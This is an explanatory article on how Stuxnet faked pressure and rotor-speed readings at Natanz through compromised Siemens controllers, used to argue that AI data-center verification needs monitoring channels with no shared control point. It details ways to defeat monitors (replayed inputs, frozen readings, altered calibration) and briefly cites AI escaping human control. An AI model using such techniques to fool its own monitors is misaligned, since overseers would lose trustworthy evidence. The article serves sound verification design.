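# Stuxnet and the faking of several monitoring channels through one compromised system

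## What makes two monitoring channels independent?

Engineers usually install many sensors in a monitoring system, partly so that a fault in one will show up as a disagreement with the rest. This works well against accidents but badly against anyone who can change all the readings. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, fed false pressure readings to both the plant staff and the alarm logic. It could do this because all those readings passed through controllers it had taken over.

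AI data centers raise a similar problem. Researchers have proposed that governments check each other's use of AI computing, in part by measuring the data centers' electricity, heat and network traffic. Whether these measurements are three separate pieces of evidence depends on the route each reading takes. A channel therefore includes both a stream of readings, such as power or temperature, and the path those readings take to whoever reads them.

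### The path of a reading

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the example of an overheating server room in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook on computers that monitor or run physical equipment. A sensor detects the heat, and staff in a control center switch on an extra air conditioner. Several machines carry the information from the room to the staff.

The sensor might be a probe whose electrical resistance changes with temperature. A wire connects it to a controller, often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves and motors. The controller turns the electrical signal into a number, say 31 degrees, and may act on it directly by speeding up a fan. It also sends the number over a network to a control server, which passes it to a data historian, a database of past readings, and to the staff's screen.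 The control center's alarms, trend charts and reports all use this same stream of readings.

Suppose an engineer clamps a power meter around the cable that feeds the room. The meter responds to electric current, so it works on a different physical principle from the probe. But if its wire runs to the same controller, the two readings differ only in how they are first measured. After that, both pass through the same controller program, network, server and database to the same screen.

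Where somebody interferes along this path also matters. If a program alters only the numbers on the screen, the historian still holds the true ones, and an engineer may find them there. If it alters the numbers in the controller, the alarms, the screen and the historian all receive false numbers. The alarms stay quiet, and an engineer who compares the screen with the historian finds that they match. NIST lists false information that disguises unauthorized changes among the incidents a plant may face. It also warns that the redundancy designers build into large control systems to protect against faults may not be enough against a malicious attack.

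Two channels are independent when no single point can alter both. A device or program that several channels pass through, and that can alter them all, is a shared control point. The search for such points must also cover systems outside the channels' paths. For example, an update server that installs software on two separate controllers can falsify the readings of both.

Two monitoring channels can share a component that is able to interrupt both but cannot secretly alter either. If each sensor attaches a cryptographic signature to its readings, a network switch that carries them can still block or delay them, but it cannot change a number without breaking the signature. Whoever monitors the readings then sees a gap or an error, which is at least a reason to investigate. However, anyone who holds the signing keys for both sensors could forge readings from both.

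By this definition, two thermometers of the same model can be independent if separate wires carry their readings to separate readers, but a thermometer and a power meter on one controller are not independent. Measuring different physical quantities still helps, because a corroded probe and a broken current sensor seldom fail at the same time, and an attacker has to invent a temperature that fits the faked power reading. However, an attacker inside the shared controller has access to both readings and can adjust one to fit the other.

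### What a shared controller does to the odds

Suppose two channels each miss a violation 10% of the time. If the misses are unrelated, both channels miss together with probability 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. Now route both through one controller, and suppose there is a 5% chance that an adversary controls it and makes both channels look normal. The other 95% of the time the channels work as before. So:

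P(both miss) = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.10 × 0.10) = 0.0595

The chance that both channels miss is about 6%, six times what it would be if their misses were unrelated, and nearly all of it comes from the controller. A third channel behind the same controller lowers the chance that all of them miss to 5.1%, and a fourth lowers it to 5.01%. Adding more channels behind that controller can't bring it below 5%, because they all fail together whenever the adversary has compromised the controller.

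A third channel with its own path does far better. If it also misses 10% of violations, the chance that all three channels miss a violation falls to about 0.6%. Even a third instrument that misses half of all violations would cut that chance to about 3% if its path were separate, which is lower than any number of excellent instruments behind the controller could achieve.

The general formula appears in a paper on auditing AI agents, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026). It gives the probability that a fault escapes several AI auditors that share components with the system they audit. If γ is the probability that a shared component makes every auditor miss the fault, and q is the probability that one auditor misses it otherwise, then the fault escapes k auditors with probability γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ. Adding auditors shrinks the second term toward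 zero, but the total never falls below γ. In the sensor example, γ is 5% and q is 10%.

The model comes from reliability engineering, where the beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In the example, each channel misses 14.5% of violations, including the 5% that the adversary hides, so the beta factor is 0.05 divided by 0.145, or about 34%. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite an industrial safety standard in which the expected beta factor for programmable electronics of diverse design is between 0.5% and 5%.

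The 1% figure is close to a best case, even for channels with wholly separate paths, because the absence of a shared control point rules out only one cause of joint failure. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 programs, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than independence predicts. Later theory explained that some inputs are hard for everybody. Similarly, in a data center, a small hidden workload draws little extra power and so gives off little extra heat, and both channels will tend to miss it even if nobody has tampered with either.

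The other reason is that the 5% is hard to estimate. An engineer can use past failures to estimate such a number for a part that wears out. But an adversary's control of a machine depends on choice and skill, so the right number depends heavily on who the adversary is.

### An intruder, or the owner

At Natanz, an intruder deceived the people who ran the plant. An intruder has to get in, stay hidden, and work with whatever machines it can reach, and the owner can fight back. Much of NIST's advice is for this situation, such as restricting network access, installing security patches, and keeping and reviewing audit trails.

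An agreement on AI would reverse the roles, because the possible deceiver would be the operator, the party that runs the data center and makes claims about what it does there. The verifier is an outside party that checks those claims without trusting them. The operator owns the building, sensors, controllers, network and database, along with the small management computers inside each server. It can install whatever software it likes on its own controller without breaking in, and its staff can help. Patches and audit trails don't protect the verifier, since the operator installs the patches and writes the audit trail.

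A verifier needs to know how likely the controller is to report false data when the operator is cheating. An operator that has decided to cheat has every reason to falsify the controller's data as well. If it does so 80% of the time, the two channels will both miss the cheating about 80% of the time, and so would two hundred channels that relied on the same controller.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider a coordinated government effort in which the chip's designer, its manufacturer, the cloud provider and the user may all collude against the verifier. In ordinary computer security, at least one of these can usually be trusted. Baker and colleagues note that outside power sensors would be unnecessary for estimating computation if the verifier could trust the performance counters on the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements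 About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) likewise expect the cheating to come from well-resourced states.

The verifier has some advantages that the staff at Natanz lacked. It knows from the start whom to suspect, and an agreement may give it the right to inspect the site and install equipment. It needs at least one outside sensor, meaning one that it owns and whose readings pass through no hardware or software that the operator controls. It also needs a rule for the channels it cannot trace, since the wiring diagram will probably come from the operator. A suitable rule is the principle that "unknown is not independent", which Ghanem and Al-Bander use to limit the independence grade of any audit whose parties do not disclose their components.

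### Why states might want to check, and the six-layer proposal

The case for verification starts from mistrust between rivals. Baker and colleagues describe risks that cross borders, such as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or that escapes human control. A state that limits its own AI work to reduce these risks may fall behind a rival that only pretends to. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development in a 2025 interview, US Vice President Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) quote the interview in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

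Diplomacy has made small, uneven progress since then. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Days later, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither government has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification methods could allow the two countries to agree on more.

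The most detailed plan for such checks is the one by Baker and colleagues. It covers computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips running for months, and it sets the verifier four tasks:

- confirm that the operator really did the work it declared;
- confirm that this work follows the rules;
- confirm that declared data centers did no undeclared work;
- confirm that there are no hidden data centers.

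A cheater will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so the whole scheme is about as strong as its weakest task. The plan therefore has six layers, each a set of methods that could in principle handle all four tasks alone.

| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips that sign a record of what they ran | Hard to secure; the verifier may not trust the suppliers |
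| Network taps | Separate devices that log data moving between chips or servers | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware beside the chips |
| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power draw, set against the declared work | Imprecise; several technical problems remain open |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff who choose to report a violation | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal |
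| Interviews | Staff who give a violation away under questioning | Depends on how well they lie |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Adversarial; third parties cannot easily check it |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but acknowledge that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested. They expect that a cheater could probably get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until research makes substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start soonest, but it is unclear how effective they would be. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the approaches they surveyed needed years of research before they could be used, although physical inspections could often substitute for missing technology. The network device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 is still a design.

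Other proposals combine checks similarly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, and four include measurements from outside the chip. The paper treats a combination of cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and re-run workloads as technically sufficient for known data centers, with a complete shutdown as the last resort. The shutdown would work whatever the sensors show. The rest of the argument holds only if the checks fail independently, which depends on details nobody has settled.

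Some of the six layers might not be independent of each other. Taps and power sensors would both sit inside the operator's building and send their data to trusted computers for analysis. Baker and colleagues expect that each layer may need a specially secured cluster for this analysis. If one cluster served both layers, anyone who corrupted it could alter both sets of results. The layers that rely on people overlap too, since a state could weaken both the whistleblower program and the interviews by confining a violation to a few well-vetted, closely watched staff. Tampering with chips or sensors also takes people, however, and each of them is a possible informant, which partly offsets these overlaps.

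## How did Stuxnet hide its sabotage from plant staff?

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks on the centrifuges at Natanz, which many accounts conflate, and each was hidden differently. The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while it fed recorded sensor readings to the control program and the screens. The later one changed the rotor speeds, and any screen that showed those speeds would probably have looked normal because the numbers had stopped updating.

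Most of what outsiders know comes from the malware's code. Ralph Langner, a German consultant on the security of industrial controllers, and a team at the US security company Symantec both analyzed it after its discovery in 2010. Analysts can tell from the code what the attackers wanted a controller to do, but it is much harder to tell how the plant was wired or which of its controllers ever ran the code. When Langner (2011) compared his findings with Symantec's, he called what he analyzed in the code "hard fact", but admitted that he did not know whether the pressure attack had ever run at Natanz.

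### Cascades and their protection system

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather near the wall, leaving the gas nearer the center slightly richer in the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. One machine enriches the gas very little, so an enrichment plant pipes many of them together in a cascade. At the time of the attacks, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges in 15 groups called stages. Gas entered at stage 10. The enriched gas (the product) moved stage by stage toward one end, and the depleted gas (the tails) moved toward the other.

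The gas in these centrifuges is at near-vacuum pressure. If the pressure rises, more gas enters each rotor and presses harder on the wall, and at a high enough pressure the gas turns solid. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, puts that pressure at about 100 millibars at room temperature.

Iran's IR-1 centrifuges followed a European design from around 1970 and broke often, so its engineers built a protection system that let a cascade keep running when individual machines failed. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor and three fast valves, which cut it off from the pipes when it began to shake. But cutting off several centrifuges in one stage raised the pressure in the others, so each stage also had an exhaust valve that released gas into a dump system. A small pressure controller read a sensor, showed the pressure on a display in the centrifuge hall, and opened the valve whenever the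 reading passed a set limit.

The main controller of the protection system was the Siemens S7-417, a large PLC. Each one handled the valves and pressure sensors of up to six cascades, or 984 centrifuges, and supplied data to the control-room screens. The attack code includes routines for a redundant version of the controller, in which a second unit takes over if the first fails, so Langner thinks the plant most likely used that version. The backup would not have stopped Stuxnet, because both units run the same program.

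### Getting into the controllers

Engineers program these controllers from Windows computers, often laptops, with Siemens software called Step 7. The oldest known version of Stuxnet spread only inside Step 7 project files, for instance on a USB stick, according to Symantec's report *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, 2013). Later versions also copied themselves over local networks and onto USB sticks. They exploited four unpatched Windows flaws and used two stolen digital certificates to pass as legitimate software, according to Symantec's main report, *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011). On a computer with Step 7, Stuxnet replaced the library that Step 7 uses to communicate with controllers. The false library checked whether a controller matched the target and, if so, added Stuxnet's code to the controller's program.

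The same library hid Stuxnet's code from inspection. When an engineer used an infected laptop to read the controller's program, the library returned a cleaned copy of the infected parts and left Stuxnet's own blocks out of the list, so the engineer would have found nothing wrong. Stuxnet thus controlled both the plant's readings and the usual means of checking the program that handled them.

### The 21-second loop

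A PLC continuously repeats a short cycle, which Langner's *417 attack code doing the man in the middle on the PLC* (2010) describes. The controller copies the program's latest commands from memory to the wires that drive the valves and motors. It then reads the sensor wires into another part of memory, runs the program and starts again. The program normally uses the copies in memory, which engineers call the process image, rather than the electrical signals. This keeps its data consistent within a cycle, but it also means the program has no way to distinguish a sensor reading from a number that other code put in the process image.

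On the S7-417, a programmer can switch off the automatic copying and do it in software. The memory that holds the inputs also accepts new values while the program runs. Stuxnet used both features, replacing the automatic copying with its own so that every sensor reading and command passed through its code. According to Langner's *Examining the man in the middle* (2010), this puzzled the analysts at first because the code usually copied everything unchanged, as the controller would have done. The extra work slowed the cycle, so Stuxnet also switched off the timer that would have reported the delay. None of this relied on a programming error that Siemens could correct.

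McDonald and colleagues reconstruct the attack as a series of states, which run roughly as follows:

1. The code waits until the plant is running steadily. At least one cascade must have run for more than 35 days, or all six together for more than 297, and most of the pressures it checks must lie in the expected range.
2. It takes 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs, one second apart, and stores them.
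3. It starts to replay the stored inputs and closes the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each cascade. It shuts off every centrifuge in the two stages at either end, where gas would normally leave, and none in stage 10, where gas comes in.
4. It waits until the pressure near stage 10 has reached about five times its expected value, or until a time limit of at most about two hours has passed.
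5. It opens most of a second set of valves and waits about three minutes.
6. For another seven minutes it continues to show false values and blocks any attempt to change the equipment's settings.
7. It clears its data and returns to the first step.

The long wait also helped the deception, because the recording would look normal only if the plant was running normally when the code made it. The code could also get readings that the recording lacked. In one cascade, it briefly reopened valves in an end stage, measured the low pressure there, and kept that value for use later in the attack. McDonald and colleagues do not explain why the code needed a low reading.

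A 21-second recording repeats about 350 times in two hours. Someone glancing at a screen would hardly notice the repetition, but a program that searched for exact repeats could have detected it.

The plant's own control program kept running throughout the attack. It received normal readings, which would not trigger an alarm, and its commands no longer reached the valves. Langner describes this as denial of control combined with denial of view. He thinks the false values inside the controller mattered far more than the false screens, which press coverage has focused on. An automatic safeguard acts only on its inputs, whereas a person looking at a false screen may still become suspicious for some other reason.

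The fivefold rise in pressure was probably not an arbitrary target. Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), an analysis by a US research group on nuclear weapons, estimates that the gas normally presses on the rotor wall at 20 to 30 torr and condenses at about 130. Five times the normal pressure would be 100 to 150 torr, close to or beyond that point. (The 130 torr is about 173 millibars, well above Langner's figure, so the exact threshold is uncertain.)

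### The pressure controllers

The loop alone would not have been enough, because the pressure controllers read their own sensors and could open the exhaust valves without instructions from the S7-417. As the pressure rose, they would have released the gas, and their displays in the hall would have shown what was happening.

The S7-417 could also operate the exhaust valves directly, which was useful for cleaning the plant. An attacker could have used this to hold them shut. But Langner (2017) points out in *Stuxnet und die Folgen* that a technician standing at one of the displays would still have seen the true pressure. He believes the attackers changed the calibration of the pressure controllers instead.

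Pressure sensors are not perfectly accurate, so the controller stores a table of corrections that it uses to convert the sensor's electrical signal into a pressure. The controller model that Langner identified at Natanz accepts corrections at eleven points and interpolates between them. Suppose a signal of 1 volt means normal pressure and 5 volts means five times normal. An attacker who can rewrite the table can make both signals mean normal pressure. The display then shows a normal value and the exhaust valve never opens, even though the sensor still works and nobody has touched its wire.

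The attackers would have needed the same trick for the sensors on the feed, product and tails pipes. With the outflow blocked, the pressure would have read too high at the feed and too low at the other two. Those readings would have closed the feed valves automatically and set off an alarm. Langner infers from the attack code that each cascade had 21 pressure controllers, 15 for the stages and six for these pipes. The controllers were the same type, so one method would have worked on all of them.

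The loop is well established from the code, but the recalibration is a plausible guess about the plant. Langner wrote in 2013 that he assumed the recalibration "with some uncertainty left". He also had to suppose that an adapter linked the pressure controllers to the S7-417, because they had no built-in connection to the plant's data network. McDonald and colleagues, who went through the same attack state by state, report no recalibration, and one detail of their account fits badly with it. The code was to end its wait when the pressure at stage 10 or 11 had risen fivefold. If the pressure controllers there reported every pressure as normal, and the S7-417 had no other source of pressure readings, the attack code could not have measured the rise. Perhaps the code had another route to the true value or fell back on its time limit, but neither report settles this.

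The table separates the two kinds of evidence.

| Channel or safeguard | During the pressure attack | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stage pressures on control-room screens | Recorded or stored normal values | Code |
| Valve positions on the screens | Recorded normal values | Code |
| Software alarms | Silent, since they used the same inputs | Follows from the code |
| Automatic commands from the protection program | Never reached the valves | Code |
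| Commands from plant staff | Blocked, at least in the last phase | Code |
| Pressure displays in the centrifuge hall | Normal readings | Langner's inference |
| Stage exhaust valves | Stayed shut while the pressure rose | Langner's inference |
| Feed, product and tails sensors, with their automatic shutdown | Normal readings, so no shutdown | Langner's inference |

If Langner is right, all of these safeguards failed through the S7-417. The screens, the alarms and the protection program depended on data that passed through it. The displays in the hall each had their own sensor and small computer, so their data did not pass through the S7-417, but they failed because it could change their settings.

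### Disputes over the valves and the unfinished code

The analysts disagreed about what the second set of valves did. McDonald and colleagues called them auxiliary valves and thought most of them controlled the flow of gas into and out of each stage. Langner replied that the first fifteen were overpressure relief valves, the exhaust valves described above. He cited footage of a control-room screen on which arrows led from the centrifuges to a separate collecting pipe. The Institute for Science and International Security also thought most of the 25 valves in the set could belong to the dump line.

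If the valves opened in the attack's final phase were exhaust valves, opening them would have let the gas out and relieved the pressure. That fits Langner's view that the attackers wanted the rotors to wear out early and avoided a sudden mass failure, which would have exposed them. The code contains the commands to the valves, but the purpose of each valve is inferred from film, photographs and the plant's naming system.

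Researchers also disagreed about whether the pressure attack worked at all. In the versions Symantec studied first, a function that should have built an essential data block produced only an error. Falliere and colleagues concluded in 2011 that this part of Stuxnet was unfinished or disabled. Langner found it implausible that it had been deliberately disabled, partly because the missing block might have belonged to the plant's own program.

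Stuxnet 0.5 largely settled the matter. It contained the missing function, which builds the block from the labels that Iranian engineers had given their valves and sensors. Somebody submitted it to a malware-scanning service in November 2007, so the attackers had a complete version by then, but Symantec recognized it only years later. McDonald and colleagues say it is unclear whether this version succeeded at Natanz. Langner accepted in his 2013 report that the later versions carried the pressure attack without running it.

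### The rotor-speed attack

The later attack, from 2009, targeted a different, smaller Siemens controller, the S7-315, which managed the motors of one cascade through frequency converters. These are programmable power supplies that set a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its current. At one turn per cycle, a motor's speed in revolutions per minute (rpm) is 60 times the frequency in hertz.

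Falliere and colleagues worked out the schedule of the sabotage. Stuxnet monitored the converters for about 13 days, until it had counted enough readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz, then waited two more hours before taking over. In the first run, it set the frequency to 1,410 hertz (84,600 rpm) for 15 minutes. Normal operation then resumed for about 27 days. In the second run, which lasted 50 minutes, it slowed the rotors to 2 hertz (120 rpm) and brought them back up to 1,064 hertz (63,840 rpm). After that, it alternated between the two runs.

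The usual figure for the centrifuges' normal speed, 63,000 rpm, comes from A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose network supplied Iran with the design. By 2017 Langner put it nearer 60,000 rpm, after estimating 59,000 from a video filmed in the centrifuge hall that year. The first run therefore raised the speed by between 34% and 43%, which put more stress on the rotor walls. The second run took the rotors through speeds at which they vibrate strongly and may break.

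According to Langner, this attack froze the speed readings instead of replaying recorded ones. Stuxnet placed its code at the beginning of the controller's program. During an attack, that code ran first and then ended the cycle before the plant's own program could run. The plant's program normally collected the current speeds from the converters and stored them in the controller's memory, where monitoring software could read them. With that program suspended, the stored speeds stayed as they had been just before the attack.

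Freezing the speed reading was crude, but it suited centrifuges, which normally run at a constant speed. Staff would expect to see the same number for weeks. A frozen pressure reading might have looked odd, because the pressure in a cascade changes as machines fail and valves open.

Stuxnet also suspended a second routine, which the controller normally ran every tenth of a second. Falliere and colleagues suggest that this routine may have handled emergency shutdowns. If so, staff who noticed a problem might have been unable to stop the machines safely. That depends on what Iranian engineers had put in the routine, which analysts cannot determine from the malware.

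### Did the speed attack replay anything?

Langner and Symantec both found the 21-second recording only in the code for the S7-417. Langner adds that the method could not have worked on the S7-315, because a programmer cannot simply switch off the smaller controller's automatic copying of inputs and outputs. Control Global's *Unlearned lessons from Stuxnet* repeats the common claim that the attackers replayed data to mislead staff in both attacks, which is wrong for the 21-second recording.

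However, Falliere and colleagues describe another kind of playback in Symantec's dossier. They write that Stuxnet recorded the converters' earlier frequencies and later sent them to WinCC, Siemens' monitoring software, through the replaced library on the Windows computer. Langner does not mention this playback in his report and insists that the speed attack did not need false data.

The two accounts may not contradict each other, because they are mainly about different machines. Langner explains what happened inside the controller, while the dossier's playback would have happened on a computer that read from it. McDonald and colleagues found that later versions intercepted several functions for reading and writing a controller's variables, which Stuxnet 0.5 did not intercept. This slightly favors the dossier's account, because a playback to WinCC would need functions of this kind, though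 they could have served other purposes too. If the speeds in the controller had already frozen, the playback would only have covered the same readings a second time.

In either case, a screen that got its speed readings from an infected S7-315 would have shown normal speeds. It is less certain that anyone at Natanz was looking at such a screen. Langner found no sign of WinCC in the available photographs and films of the control rooms, though he thought it might have run on panels inside the centrifuge hall.

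The speed attack falsified far less than the pressure attack had. It did not touch the S7-417, so the protection system could still detect a broken centrifuge, isolate it and change its dot on the control-room screen from green to gray. But the staff were used to gray dots. An official press photograph from 2008 shows two of them on a screen in front of Iran's president.

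## What evidence at Natanz lay outside Stuxnet's reach?

Several kinds of evidence at Natanz did not depend on the infected controllers. Stuxnet could change the numbers in a controller, but it could not repair or hide failed centrifuges. These appeared as gray dots on the screen, and staff eventually had to remove them from the building. The staff could also hear the machines. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether states divert nuclear material to weapons, counted the cascades, checked the weight of the uranium and filmed the doors. This evidence showed that centrifuges were breaking in unusual numbers, but it arrived late and did not reveal the cause.

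### The sound of the centrifuge hall

Sound was the only evidence outside Stuxnet's reach that anyone could have noticed during an attack. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the rotor-speed attack, which ordered all 164 rotors in a cascade to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again. If the plant monitored its motors with Siemens' WinCC software, Stuxnet would have synchronized the attack across as many as six cascades, making it easier to hear. But people in the hall wore protective headsets, and Langner cites no witness who noticed anything.

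The pitch may also have changed less than Stuxnet's commands would imply, because rotors that spin this fast take a long time to slow down. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) suggest that the frequency might have dropped by less than 200 hertz before the 50-minute attack ended. If the hum follows the rotor speed, a drop from 1,064 to 864 hertz is between three and four semitones. Anyone who heard those two notes one after the other would notice the difference, but a slide that takes most of an hour, in a hall with thousands of other machines, is easier to miss.

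### What the cameras recorded

The IAEA had a camera on each of the plant's doors, mainly to catch Iran moving equipment in secret. *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack*, an early 2011 Washington Post story by Warrick that relies on unnamed diplomats, is the best public account of the footage. Over about six months, from late 2009 to the spring of 2010, the cameras filmed workers taking out crates of broken equipment and bringing in hundreds of new centrifuges. Two European diplomats with access to the agency's files estimated that 900 to 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges had broken.

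Inspectors looked at the centrifuges but could not work out why they had failed. Iran told them that the machines had stood idle for several months and needed refurbishing. In March 2010, before anyone outside knew about the malware, Albright and Walrond (2010) wrote in *Supplement to Iran's Gas Centrifuge Program* that Iran had no obligation to explain its reasons to the IAEA. They thought the cascades had probably run into trouble, but they also considered that Iran might be moving some of the machines to another site. That would have been the more alarming explanation for the IAEA, which looks for secret enrichment plants.

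### The counts in module A26

The IAEA also published counts of working cascades about every three months. Most of the trouble appeared in module A26, the plant's second module, which had 18 cascades and 2,952 centrifuges. The table combines figures compiled by Albright and colleagues with figures from two IAEA reports, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2010) for January and a later report (IAEA, 2010) for August. A cascade "under vacuum" is usually spinning but has no uranium gas going in.

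| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 28 August 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

By the end of January, Iran had disconnected what the agency called "a number of centrifuges" in 11 cascades. Those cascades held 1,804 machines, but the agency did not say how many Iran had disconnected. Albright and colleagues estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000, or roughly six cascades' worth, and inferred that these had broken. The problem was not apparent from the plant's total of installed centrifuges, which fell only from 8,692 in November to 8,610 in late January because it still included the 11 damaged cascades.

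IR-1 centrifuges also broke in normal operation, at a rate as high as 10% a year according to officials close to the IAEA. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose about 870 machines a year, or about 435 in six months. The diplomats' account gives a loss of 900 to 1,000, more than twice that number, so the losses were clearly unusual. But normal breakage would have hidden a smaller attack. If Stuxnet had broken 100 extra centrifuges in six months, the total would have been about 535, and inspectors could easily have blamed a bad batch.

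By Iran's estimate, however, average production of enriched uranium rose from 86 kilograms a month to 117 in the weeks after late November 2009, with one fewer cascade operating. The agency could partly check this using readings from the plant's own scales, which had been independently calibrated. It found 159 kilograms of product in the cylinders, while Iran said it had made 257. Albright and Walrond thought the rest was probably still in cold traps, which freeze the gas before it reaches the cylinders, though they found the gap rather large.

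One of Warrick's diplomats said the Iranians were "determined that the IAEA's reports would not show any drop in production". The plant's managers rushed to replace every machine they removed, so they were trying to keep one of the outside measurements looking normal. Albright and colleagues found that the plant needed more gas for each kilogram of product between February and August 2010. This may have been a sign of damage, but they could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason.

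### The dispute over cause and effect

At first, outsiders blamed the centrifuges. In February 2010, Ploughshares Fund's news digest *Iranian Technical Difficulties Raise Questions About Enrichment Capabilities* summarized a Washington Post report that attributed Iran's setbacks to equipment failures and other difficulties.

In December 2010, Albright and colleagues still took seriously the possibility that Iran had made or assembled the centrifuges in module A26 badly. But it would be unusual for a second module to be worse than the first, and poor workmanship did not explain why the machines had lasted so long before they failed.

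The case for Stuxnet rests largely on how closely its code matches the IR-1 centrifuge. After slowing the rotors, the code returns them to 1,064 hertz, the nominal frequency a government official had given for the centrifuge in a mid-2008 interview, before the speed attack began. The highest frequency in the code, 1,410 hertz, would bring the rotor wall to about 443 meters per second, close to the maximum the aluminum tube can withstand, which is about 440 to 450.

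This is good evidence of what the attackers wanted to break, but weaker evidence that they broke it. Stuxnet attacked only if it found enough frequency converters of two makes, one Iranian and one Finnish, and Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had either. The IAEA did not know, because Iran had never declared its converters or let inspectors see the control equipment in enough detail. Inspecting a few cabinets might have ruled Stuxnet out or made it much more likely. Without such an inspection, Albright and colleagues called it "a reasonable explanation" and left the question open.

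At the end of 2010, Langner thought Stuxnet had damaged many more than 984 centrifuges and expected the next IAEA inspection to make this clear. By 2013 he was more cautious, warning that any problems in the agency's 2009 reports could in theory have had a completely different cause, since nobody outside knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected. I think the later position is right, because another inspection could only have produced another count of broken centrifuges, which would not show what broke them.

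The size of the effect is also in dispute. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number" of centrifuges. In a draft that Warrick quotes, Albright's institute concluded that Stuxnet had helped slow the plant's expansion in 2010 without delaying the buildup of enriched uranium. Langner estimated that Stuxnet set the whole program back two years, although Iran always had at least half as many spare centrifuges as operating ones.

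Modest losses could mean that the weapon failed or that the attackers held back. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* quotes Langner's estimate that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, so that the damage would pass for poor reliability. Albright made a similar point in The Jerusalem Post's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz*. The Institute for Science and International Security later thought that the pressure attack could also have damaged many machines without arousing suspicion. If they are right, the attackers aimed for the level of damage at which centrifuge counts are hardest to interpret.

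### How the malware came to light

In June 2010, VirusBlokAda, a little-known antivirus company in Belarus, discovered Stuxnet while troubleshooting computers in Iran that kept crashing and restarting, a problem unrelated to the centrifuges. Zetter, a journalist who wrote a book about Stuxnet, says the company's researchers found a handful of malicious files on one of the computers. Langner writes that the company "practically stumbled over" the malware. He thinks later versions were conspicuous because of how they spread, whereas the 2007 version had looked much like an ordinary Step 7 project.

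Connecting the files to the broken machines took another six months. On December 9, 2010, *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, a report for the US Congress, still described the actual target as unknown (Kerr, Rollins and Theohary, 2010). Two weeks later, Albright and colleagues published their comparison of the attack code with the IAEA's counts, about ten months after the agency had reported the disconnected cascades.

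Nobody is known to have compared the outside evidence with the plant's own data while the attacks were going on. The IAEA had the counts and the footage but not the controllers' readings. The staff had the readings and the broken rotors, but these could have misled them, because steady speed readings and a thousand broken rotors suggest that the rotors were weak. They needed a second measurement of the speed to expose the false readings. A microphone in the hall could have provided one, if somebody had checked the recording against the speeds in the plant's computers. A verifier at an AI data center would need such a comparison even more, since hidden computation may leave no physical damage.

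### Could the staff have caught it?

There is a good case that they could. On July 22, 2009, almost a year before the discovery in Belarus, an engineer at Neda, an Iranian contractor, asked for help on a Siemens user forum. All the PCs at his company were getting errors from a Step 7 library file, the kind that Stuxnet replaced, and he suspected a virus. Hot Air's *An unprecedented look at Stuxnet, the world's first digital weapon* (2014) describes a test he had run. When he moved files to a clean computer on a disc, nothing happened, but when he used a flash drive, the new computer developed the same fault.

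Langner lists other clues. A search for a single file name would have identified an infected engineering computer. If the plant used WinCC, an infected computer would have queried the controllers every five seconds for data that the plant's program did not contain. He believes a proper analysis of that traffic would have exposed the attack within hours. Engineers might also have noticed that the controllers stopped running the plant's program for up to an hour at a time. Iran also had reason to suspect sabotage, since a foreign intelligence service had reportedly tampered with frequency converters at the Natanz pilot plant.

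But most of these clues were useful only to someone who already doubted the controllers. Langner himself says that engineers would first have needed a hint that something was wrong with the rotor speeds. The staff had a more familiar explanation, because this centrifuge model had always broken often, and the speed readings gave them no reason to abandon it. The Neda engineer suspected a virus, but he was looking at faulty office software, and his post did not connect the virus to centrifuges.

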